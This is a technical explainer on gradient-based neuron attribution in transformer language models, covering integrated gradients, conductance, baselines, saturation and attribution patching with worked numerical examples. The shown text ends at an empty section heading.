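# Using gradients to find the neurons behind a language model's output, and the limits of tests on single-token facts

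## Neurons, tokens and facts in a language model

Neuron attribution is a family of methods for finding which neurons in a language model contributed to a particular output, and by how much. Given the text "The capital of Ireland is", a model such as Llama-2-7B continues with "Dublin". The model has several hundred thousand neurons and uses the same ones for every text it processes. To find the neurons that led it to produce "Dublin" here, gradient-based methods measure how the probability of "Dublin", or some other number computed from the model's output, responds to changes in each neuron. Researchers developed these methods mostly on short facts like this one, where the answer is a single word. It is much less clear how well they work when the answer is an explanation or a paragraph.

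### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The outline of the computation here follows Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. If $x$ is the vector at one position on entering a layer, then, leaving out a normalisation step before each block,

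$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

(The attention term also depends on the vectors at the other positions.) After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one number per token, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

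$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. If the logit of "Dublin" is 2 higher than that of "Cork", then "Dublin" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "Cork", whatever the other logits are. This matters for attribution because the researcher has to choose one number to explain. A neuron that raised every logit by the same amount would look important if that number were the logit of "Dublin", but irrelevant if it were the probability.

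Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every block in the model. One part of a neuron's effect, its own share of the logit, is therefore easy to calculate. But a neuron in an early or middle layer also changes the input of every later layer, and those layers respond nonlinearly. To capture this indirect effect, a researcher has to change the neuron and rerun the model, or compute a gradient.

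### What counts as a neuron

The feed-forward block of the original transformer has two weight matrices. The first expands the vector from $d$ numbers to a longer hidden layer of $m$ numbers, a nonlinear function $g$ acts on each of these separately, and the second matrix projects the result back to $d$ numbers:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}, \qquad a_i = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},i}).$$

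Each $i$ is a neuron and $a_i$ is its activation. The vector $w_{\text{in},i}$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the neuron adds $w_{\text{out},i}$, scaled by $a_i$, to the residual stream. If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, $a_i$ is never negative.

Llama, Mistral and most other current open models use a different block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions with a third matrix, which acts as a gate. The version called SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. Its formula is

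$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. To keep the number of parameters constant despite the extra matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The gated versions predicted text slightly better than the ReLU block. Shazeer offered no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence".

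A gated block contains several quantities with the same index $i$, and papers differ on which one they treat as the neuron's value. The usual choice is the product $a_i = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate},i})\,(x \cdot w_{\text{up},i})$, which the model multiplies by the $i$-th output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) both use this product. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) uses only the second factor, $x \cdot w_{\text{up},i}$. The index $i$ refers to the same neuron in both conventions. As long as the gate stays at its actual value, setting the second factor to zero also sets the product to zero, and doubling the second factor doubles the product.

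The gate changes how to interpret an activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the product can be strongly negative when the gate is open and the second factor is far below zero. The neuron then subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. A search for the largest positive activations would miss such a neuron, even one with a large effect on the answer.

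Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with a hidden size of 11,008, which makes

$$32 \times 11{,}008 = 352{,}256$$

neurons. BERT-base, the model in much of the early work, has 12 layers of 3,072, or 36,864 neurons. These figures count each neuron once, although it takes a separate activation at every token position. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two different components, and on that way of counting a prompt of six tokens gives Llama-2-7B more than 2.1 million candidates.

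One could rotate the coordinates of a purely linear layer and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the network's behavior, so no single coordinate of that layer has a special status. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this. Ferrando and colleagues therefore conclude that single neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own than single coordinates elsewhere, such as those of the block's output. Arora and colleagues tested this idea on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that suffice to reproduce the model's choice between, say, "is" and "are". Circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the block's output.

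Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. This is a serious problem for labeling neurons, but a smaller one for attribution, which measures how much a neuron mattered for one output.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) largely prompted researchers to look for facts in the feed-forward blocks. The paper starts from the sum in the formula for the two-matrix block. A key-value memory compares a query with a list of stored keys and returns the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches. The feed-forward block does nearly the same, with the input vectors $w_{\text{in},i}$ as keys, the output vectors $w_{\text{out},i}$ as values and the activations as weights, except that it does not normalise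 the weights to add up to one. For the fact about Ireland, a neuron might have a key that matches a context about Ireland and a value that raises the logit of "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze mention such a neuron as an illustration, not as a finding.

Geva and colleagues tested the keys and the values separately in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. To test the keys, they picked 10 random neurons from each layer and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. The fragments for lower-layer neurons often just ended in the same word, while those for upper-layer neurons more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

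The evidence on the values is weaker. The experimenters multiplied each value vector by the model's output embeddings to rank the vocabulary, then checked whether the top token matched the token that followed the fragment with the highest activation. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons.

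A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. When the predictions did match, the predicted word was often a very common one, such as "the" or "of". The analogy with a memory therefore supports looking for facts in these layers, but it gives little reason to expect one neuron per fact. A fact is more likely to depend on a set of neurons whose contributions add up.

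The memory view carries over to gated blocks with little change. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) takes the vectors in $W_{\text{down}}$ as the values and the gated product as the weight on each. Researchers also still use the memory view to interpret models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations into more readable parts, and finds the memories nearly as interpretable.

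### Triplet facts and fill-in-the-blank queries

Looking for the neurons behind a fact requires a standard way to prompt a model for it. Most studies use triplet facts, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned such triplets into fill-in-the-blank sentences, or cloze queries. They wrote a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then inserted the subject and left the object blank. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object. They acknowledged that another template sometimes works better, so a test with one template gives a lower bound on what a model knows. Their test set included only single-token objects.

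Most of this early work used BERT, a model trained to predict words hidden at random positions from the text on both sides. It is not a text generator in the present sense. For a cloze query, the experimenter puts a mask token in the blank and reads the model's prediction at that position. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), which introduced the best-known gradient method for facts, therefore examines the neurons at the masked position.

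Llama, Mistral and other current models generate text from left to right. They predict each token at the position just before it, using only the text up to that point. In the example, the model computes "Dublin" at the position of "is". This restricts the templates that can be used. BERT can handle "[object] and its product [subject]", where the blank comes first, but a left-to-right model would have to fill the blank before seeing the rest of the template. However, a left-to-right model is not limited to one blank, because it can append its prediction to the text and predict again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. An answer of forty tokens therefore comes from forty separate predictions, each with its own logits and activations.

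### Activation, intervention and gradient

Researchers have three main ways of deciding which neurons matter for a query. The simplest is to run the model once and pick the neurons with the highest activations. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a first screening step, since a later layer may cancel a highly active neuron's output. The method also tends to select neurons that are active on almost any text. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* used it as a baseline with BERT. The neurons it picked for a fact had an average activation of 2.47 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the object (with the object masked), and 2.24 on random texts.

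An intervention gives more direct evidence. The experimenter changes a neuron's activation, lets the rest of the computation run on from there, and compares the new output with the old one. The common operations differ only in the value that they substitute for the activation $a_i$:

- Zero ablation sets $a_i$ to 0, which removes the neuron's contribution entirely.
- Mean ablation sets $a_i$ to its average over a dataset, which removes only what is particular to this input.
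- Doubling, also called amplification, sets $a_i$ to $2a_i$.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the query about Ireland and an average of 2.8 over many other texts. Zero ablation lowers the activation by 3.0 and mean ablation by only 0.2. If the probability of "Dublin" falls sharply in the first case and barely changes in the second, the model relies on the neuron, but in much the same way as it does for other texts. Another drawback of zero ablation, which Arora and colleagues note, is that an activation of exactly zero may be far from anything the neuron normally produces, so that some of the damage comes from putting the model in an unfamiliar state. This is one reason they use mean ablation for their main results. Zero ablation remains common because it is simple and needs no reference dataset. Doubling changes the activation by the same amount as zero ablation but in the opposite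 direction, so a negative activation becomes more negative.

The experimenter also has to choose which token positions to intervene at. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets its selected neurons to zero at every position except the first, a much broader change than setting them to zero only where the model predicts the answer.

Testing neurons by intervening on them one at a time takes one run of the model per neuron, so a full search of Llama-2-7B at a single token position would need 352,256 runs for a single query. A gradient measures how fast the chosen output number changes as each activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for all the neurons together. However, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while setting an activation to zero is often a large one. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline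 to the actual activation, are one attempt to correct for this. In practice, researchers often use gradients to choose candidate neurons, then ablate those few or double their activations to check whether the answer depends on them.

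## How a gradient becomes a score for one neuron

Let $F$ be the target function, the number the researcher has chosen to explain, such as the probability of "Dublin". For a fixed prompt, $F$ is a function of the activations. Some attribution scores use the slope of $F$ at only one point, while others use it over a range of activations.

### The gradient and its product with the activation

The gradient for neuron $i$ is the partial derivative

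$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$$

at the activations that the model actually computed. It measures sensitivity. If $g_i$ is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises $F$ by about 0.005. If $g_i$ is negative, raising the activation makes "Dublin" less likely.

A neuron's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron's activation, not how much the neuron contributes to it. A neuron with an activation of 0 adds nothing to the residual stream, but its gradient can still be large if activating it would make "Dublin" more probable. The gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output vector leaves the model's behavior unchanged but halves the neuron's gradient.

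Multiplying the gradient by the activation solves both problems. The product $a_i g_i$ is zero for an inactive neuron, and it stays the same under the rescaling. It is also a first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation. If $F$ followed a straight line with slope $g_i$ through the current point, it would fall by $a_i g_i$ when the activation dropped to 0. For a baseline $a'_i$ other than 0, the estimate becomes $(a_i - a'_i)\,g_i$, which attribution patching uses. The estimate is exact if $F$ is a linear function of the activation, and it can be badly wrong otherwise.

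### Saturation

Imagine a model in which the probability of the right answer depends on a single neuron:

$$p = \sigma(6a - 3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

On the current prompt the neuron has an activation of 1, so $p = \sigma(3) = 0.953$. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$, a fall of 0.905. The gradient of this function is $6p(1-p)$, which at $a = 1$ comes to 0.271. Since the activation is 1, gradient times activation is also 0.271, less than a third of the true effect. The values between the two endpoints show what went wrong:

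| Activation $a$ | Probability $p$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.271 |
| 0.25 | 0.182 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.895 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.271 |

About 70 percent of the rise in probability happens between activations of 0.25 and 0.75. At an activation of 1, the probability is near its maximum and the curve has flattened. This flattening, called saturation, makes gradient times activation least reliable where the model's output probability is highest. If the activation were 2 instead of 1, zeroing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.952, but gradient times activation would be only about 0.0015.

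Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give a case where the gradient vanishes completely. A unit $y = 2x$ feeds into a second unit that cannot exceed 1. With $x = 1$, $y$ is 2 and the output is stuck at its ceiling, so the gradient with respect to $y$ is zero even though the whole output came through $y$. (The paper writes the second unit as $\max(y,1)$, but the example only works with $\min(y,1)$.)

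Gradient times activation can also be too large. For example, a unit that outputs $\max(y-1,\,0)$ has an output of 0.1 and a gradient of 1 when $y = 1.1$, so its score is 1.1, eleven times its output. The straight-line estimate applies the gradient of 1 over the whole range from 0 to 1.1, but the output only starts to increase once $y$ passes 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the same function to make this point, although they place $y$ just below 1, where the gradient is zero.

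Using the logit as the target function removes part of the problem. In the one-neuron model the logit is $6a - 3$, whose gradient is 6 everywhere, so gradient times activation gives the exact effect on the logit. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) uses scores from before the softmax for this reason. It also subtracts the average over all classes, so that a neuron that raises every class equally gets no credit. But using the logit removes only the saturation that the final softmax causes. In a real model, a neuron's effect still passes through the nonlinear steps of all the later layers.

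### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by using gradients from the whole way between a baseline and the actual value. They designed the method, integrated gradients, for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, but the formula works equally well for a vector of activations $a$ with a baseline $a'$:

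$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t\,(a - a')\big)\,dt.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the activations move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the score multiplies this average by the distance that neuron $i$ has moved. In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

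$$\text{IG}_i \approx \frac{a_i - a'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\Big(a' + \frac{k}{m}(a - a')\Big).$$

With a baseline of zero and $m = 1$, this is just gradient times activation. With $m = 4$, the one-neuron example uses the last four gradients in the table:

$$\frac{0.895 + 1.500 + 0.895 + 0.271}{4} = 0.890.$$

Four gradients bring the estimate from 0.271 to within 2 percent of the true value of 0.905, and twenty bring the error below 0.001. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the original recommendation was 20 to 300 steps. Real networks need more steps than this example because their gradients can fluctuate sharply along the line.

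The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the total change in the target:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(a) - F(a').$$

This follows from the chain rule. Each small step along the line changes $F$ by the sum, over all neurons, of the gradient with respect to that neuron times the neuron's small step. Adding up these changes gives the total change in $F$, and grouping the terms by neuron gives the scores. Completeness can also be used to check the computation, because if the computed scores do not add up to the difference in $F$, the sum needs more steps.

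Completeness does not determine the scores, because it holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the actual values, and a curved path can give each neuron a different share than the straight line does. Sundararajan and colleagues used a list of axioms to argue for the straight line. The axioms included completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores) and a rule that a variable with no effect on the function gets zero. They claimed that only path methods satisfy these axioms, and that among path methods, the straight line treats interchangeable variables alike.

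That claim turned out to be false. Lundstrom and colleagues traced it to a theorem about sharing costs among customers, which assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so scores can be negative. In that case, a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, and the theorem does not cover such paths. The claim holds if we add an axiom that forbids negative scores whenever $F$ never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later found four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results concern how to divide a total consistently, and they don't guarantee that ablating a neuron with a high score will have much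 effect.

### Moving one neuron or many

The formula for integrated gradients leaves open which activations belong to the vector $a$. The smallest choice is a single neuron, with everything else in its layer at its actual value. The integral is then an ordinary one in a single variable, and

$$\int_0^{a_i} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,da_i = F(a_i) - F(0).$$

The right-hand side is exactly the effect of zeroing the neuron, which is 0.905 in the one-neuron model. Setting the neuron to zero and rerunning the model once gives the same number with less computation and no gradients. Integrated gradients save work only when we change many neurons together, because each step then needs only one backward pass for all of them.

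This matters for how to read *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. The text defines the attribution score for one neuron at a time. It describes gradually changing that neuron from 0 to its original value and adding up the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer. On that definition the score would simply be the effect of zero ablation. The reported running time, however, is 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. With 20 steps for each of BERT-base's neurons, separate paths would take

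$$36{,}864 \times 20 \times 9 \approx 6.6 \text{ million}$$

gradient computations, or about half a million per second. Scaling all 3,072 neurons of a layer together would take only $12 \times 20 \times 9 = 2{,}160$. The code therefore almost certainly scales a whole layer at once, and the scores divide up the effect of zeroing the entire layer at the masked position. They do not measure what happens when one neuron goes to zero on its own.

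Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, moves even more of the model. The path runs through the network's input $x$, from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual one, and every neuron changes as its input changes. The conductance of neuron $j$ is the part of the input's integrated gradients that flows through that neuron:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

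Computing this directly was slow, and the original ablation test covered only 100 images as a result. Shrikumar and colleagues then showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. By the chain rule, the terms $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial a_j/\partial x_i$ add up to the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path, so

$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{dt}\,dt \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big[a_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) - a_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big],$$

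where $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ are evenly spaced points from the baseline input to the actual one. At each point, one computes the gradient for the neuron and multiplies it by how much the activation has changed since the previous point. Shrikumar and colleagues called this version neuron integrated gradients. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to a cross-encoder, a model that scores how well a document matches a search query.

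Although the input moves in a straight line, a neuron's activation can change direction along the way. It might start at 0, rise to 2 halfway along and end at 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that conductance is then a path method whose path doubles back, a kind that the original uniqueness claim did not account for.

The three choices give scores with different totals:

| What moves along the path | What the scores mean |
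|---|---|
| One neuron, from 0 to its activation | Each score is the effect of zeroing that neuron alone |
| All neurons of one layer at one position, from 0 to their activations | The scores add up to the effect of zeroing all of them together |
| The input, from a baseline input to the actual one | The scores for a layer add up to the difference in $F$ between the two inputs, if all information passes through that layer |

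The condition in the last row fails for the feed-forward blocks of a transformer. The proof of completeness splits the network into two parts, so that the second part depends on the input only through the layer's neurons. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each feed-forward block, and attention brings in more from other positions. The conductances of the neurons in one block therefore generally add up to less or more than the full difference, and the paths that bypass the block account for the remainder.

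### Two neurons that back each other up

The choice of path matters most when neurons can replace one another. Suppose the probability depends on two neurons,

$$p = \sigma\big(6(a+b) - 3\big),$$

and both have an activation of 1. Then $p = \sigma(9)$, or 0.9999. Zeroing one neuron leaves $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, a loss of only 0.047. Zeroing both leaves $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$, a loss of 0.952. A test that removes neurons one at a time would find that neither matters much, although the answer depends completely on the pair. On a joint path, both activations rise from 0 to 1 together. By completeness the two scores add up to 0.952, and since the neurons are interchangeable, each gets 0.476.

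Now raise the threshold, so that the model needs both neurons:

$$p = \sigma\big(6(a+b) - 9\big).$$

With both activations at 1, $p$ is 0.953. Zeroing either neuron alone lowers it to 0.047, a drop of 0.905, and zeroing both lowers it by 0.952. Each neuron's score along the joint path is again 0.476. The joint scores are identical in the two models, even though zeroing one neuron lowers $p$ by 0.047 in the first and 0.905 in the second. A high joint score shows that a neuron belongs to a group that matters, but not whether the model would still give the answer without that neuron.

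A joint score can be zero for a neuron that the answer depends on. If $F = \min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, then $b$ is larger than $a$ along the straight line from zero, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero there. The first neuron gets a score of 1 and the second gets a score of 0, yet setting either neuron to zero makes the output zero.

Scaling one layer at a time detects backup neurons only within that layer. If $a$ and $b$ in the first example are in different layers and neither affects the other, scaling $a$'s layer leaves $b$ at 1, and $a$ gets a score of 0.047. Conductance moves the input, so it can change both neurons at once. Each would get 0.476 if they rose at the same rate.

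Dhamdhere and colleagues worked with an image classifier and treated each filter, a group of neurons with shared weights, as one unit. They ablated the filters one at a time and compared the drop in the predicted class's score with several attribution scores. They used the class score before the softmax, which avoided the worst of the saturation. Gradient times activation had the highest correlation with the drop, at 0.92, compared with 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They called the result an artifact, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. That explains the result but is little reason to dismiss it, since gradient times activation was still the better guide here for predicting the effect of a single ablation.

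Conductance did better than gradient times activation in a test of how well each method finds filters typical of an image class. The researchers used each method to choose filters, then trained classifiers on those filters to tell five image classes apart. With five filters, the classifiers reached 69 percent accuracy using conductance and 57 percent using gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88 and 84 percent.

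Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons instead of single ones. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they took the 10 percent of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from those on an all-black image, and set them all to their black-image values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Completeness guarantees that the two match when the whole layer changes, but not when only a subset does. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for integrated gradients with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100 steps. Multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation gave a similar error, 457.3, and took 14 seconds, compared with 564 for the 10-step version. The error most likely arose because integrated gradients uses a path on which all the neurons change, while the test changed only some of them. It did not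 come from approximating the integral too coarsely, since using more steps did not reduce it.

Shrikumar and colleagues warned that the faster method might not do as well elsewhere, because saturation can still distort its scores. They also tried DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with those on a reference input and needs no integral. Its error in the second layer was 146, against 256 for integrated gradients, and it ran in 15 seconds. But DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

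### What the baseline changes

A score always measures a neuron's contribution relative to some other state, called the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the baseline as a stand-in for the absence of a feature. For a neuron, the natural choices are zero and the neuron's average over many texts, which match the two kinds of ablation. *Interpretability*, a forum post on integrated gradients between layers, considers both and finds that neither settles how to treat the bias terms, the constants that some networks add to their activations.

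For language models, the most important alternative is to take the baseline from a contrasting input. To study "The capital of Ireland is", a researcher can use the neuron's activations on "The capital of France is" as the baseline. The score then measures how much the neuron contributed to the difference between the model's answers to the two prompts, rather than to one answer alone.

Suppose the neuron in the one-neuron model has an activation of 1 on the prompt about Ireland and 0.8 on the prompt about France. Its score is 0.905 with a baseline of zero, but $\sigma(3) - \sigma(1.8) = 0.094$ with the contrasting baseline of 0.8. A neuron that promotes the names of capitals in general could easily show this pattern. If its activation on the prompt about France were 1.5, the score would be $-0.045$, meaning that the neuron makes the answer slightly less likely relative to that prompt. All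 three scores are equally correct because, when only one neuron changes, each is the exact effect of setting the activation to a different value (0, 0.8 or 1.5).

If the path runs straight between the two sets of activations, a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, whatever its gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same problem in images. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero, even the pixels that make up a blackbird. One remedy is to average the scores over several baselines, such as a black image and a white one, or a sample of training images. Completeness then holds in a modified form, with the scores adding up to the difference between $F$ on the input and its average over the baselines.

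A contrasting baseline can still help narrow down candidates. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes copying neuron activations from one prompt to another to try to make the model give the first prompt's answer to the second. Many neurons with large gradients had nearly the same activation on both prompts, and copying their activations did not transfer the answer. Copying activations also failed for the many neurons with large activation differences but small gradients. The product of the gradient and the activation difference was a better guide than either alone. The experiments were informal and used a small set of prompts, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

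Conductance also needs a baseline for the input, which is harder to choose for text than for images. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest an embedding vector of all zeros, which corresponds to no word. A contrasting prompt is real text, but the points between two prompts' embeddings generally match no tokens. Scaling a layer's activations directly avoids mixing embeddings, but activations scaled to half their size may be just as unlike the later layers' usual inputs.

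### The objection that gradients are local

A gradient-based score relies on a local, linear description of a neuron's effect on the output, which may be a poor guide to what happens when the neuron is removed. The one-neuron example shows that this can be true even when the gradient is exactly right.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?* gives an example from a real model. The researcher varied the activation of one neuron in layer 18 on a prompt whose answer is "Austin" and measured the gap between the logit of "Austin" and that of "the". Increases of 0.25 to 2 widened the gap by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Larger increases, large decreases and ablation all sharply reduced it. No single slope fits this pattern. The gradient at the actual activation has the right sign for small changes but does not show where the effect reverses.

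Integration partly answers the objection because it accounts for every change in the slope of $F$ between the baseline and the actual activation. With one neuron and enough steps, it is exact. In the first example, setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability by 0.905, and an integral that starts at zero captures this drop. But it contains no information about what happens above the actual activation, where doubling the neuron from 1 to 2 raises the probability by only 0.047. When many neurons change together, the integral is still exact for the group, but each neuron's share depends on the path.

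The more direct way to handle errors in the gradient scores is to intervene on the selected neurons afterwards. If the gradient is used only to produce a shortlist, its errors do less damage, because a neuron that scored too high will fail this test. The test is simple. *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, a coding tutorial, sets one neuron in layer 9 of BERT to zero at the masked position and compares the probabilities of the candidate words before and after. But the shortlist can leave out neurons that matter, because a saturated neuron can have a gradient close to zero and so never be tested.

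The test can also show that a ranking carries little information. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the neurons of an image classifier by their average conductance over the training images, then removed them in order. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy, and removing the lowest-ranked first did less harm than removing neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, so the same formula had given a nearly useless ranking, which only the ablations revealed. The researchers suggest that importance is spread evenly across that layer, as one might expect in a classifier with 1,000 categories.

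## Scoring every neuron in a large model

Integrated gradients need a forward and a backward pass through the model for every point on the path. When only one layer's activations move along the path, each pass gives scores for that layer alone. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so with 20 steps per layer the method takes

$$32 \times 20 = 640$$

passes for one token position in one prompt. Gradient times activation takes a single pass for all 352,256 neurons at every position. Researchers often average scores over many prompts, and for 300 prompts the comparison is 192,000 passes against 300.

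Integrated gradients takes longer than a one-pass method, but the difference is manageable on a small model. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) scored the 131,072 neurons of Pythia-1B at one token position, using 400 examples. A one-pass method took about 40 seconds on a single GPU, and integrated gradients took about two minutes.

Moving the input instead of a layer, as conductance does, saves passes, because 20 steps then take only 20 passes in total. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) does this and multiplies each neuron's average gradient over the steps by the total change in its activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this is not quite conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant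 rate, but otherwise they can differ even in sign. For example, a neuron's activation might rise from 0 to 2 over the first half of the path, where its gradient is 1, and fall to 0.5 over the second half, where its gradient is 3. Its conductance is then $1 \times 2 + 3 \times (-1.5) = -2.5$, but multiplying the average gradient by the total change gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

### Attribution patching

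Activation patching is an intervention that replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in a 2023 post, estimates the effect of doing this to each neuron in the model:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every activation $a'_i$.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every activation $a_i$.
3. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the target function for every neuron in one backward pass from the original prompt.
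4. Score each neuron as $(a_i - a'_i)\,g_i$, the estimated drop in the target if $a'_i$ replaced $a_i$.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons the model has. Because it relies on a single gradient, it can miss important components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined two ways this happens and proposed a corrected version called AtP*.

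One of these is saturation inside attention. An attention head weights each position by applying a softmax to scores computed from vectors called queries and keys. Suppose there are two positions, and the first has a score 8 higher than the second. The first position then gets a weight of 0.9997, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the gap is only 0.0003. If patching a query lowered the gap by 10, the weight would fall to 0.12, but the gradient estimate is a fall of about 0.003. AtP* corrects this for queries and keys by recomputing the softmax with the patched values and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. This adds little computation because only the softmax is recomputed. The correction does not help with a neuron in an earlier layer whose effect has to pass through the same saturated softmax.

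The other problem is cancellation, and it affects neurons directly. A neuron may raise the answer's logit by 2.0 through its own output, while a later layer responds to that output by lowering the logit by 1.0, so the true effect is 1.0. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response as 1.95, the estimated total is 0.05, and the neuron drops out of the ranking. AtP* runs a separate backward pass for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the scores. In the example, the pass that blocks the later layer gives the neuron a score of 2.0, which helps to keep it in the ranking. For Llama-2-7B this means 32 backward passes, still far fewer than 640. But because the method averages absolute values, its scores no longer distinguish neurons that raise the answer's logit from neurons that lower it.

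### A score without gradients

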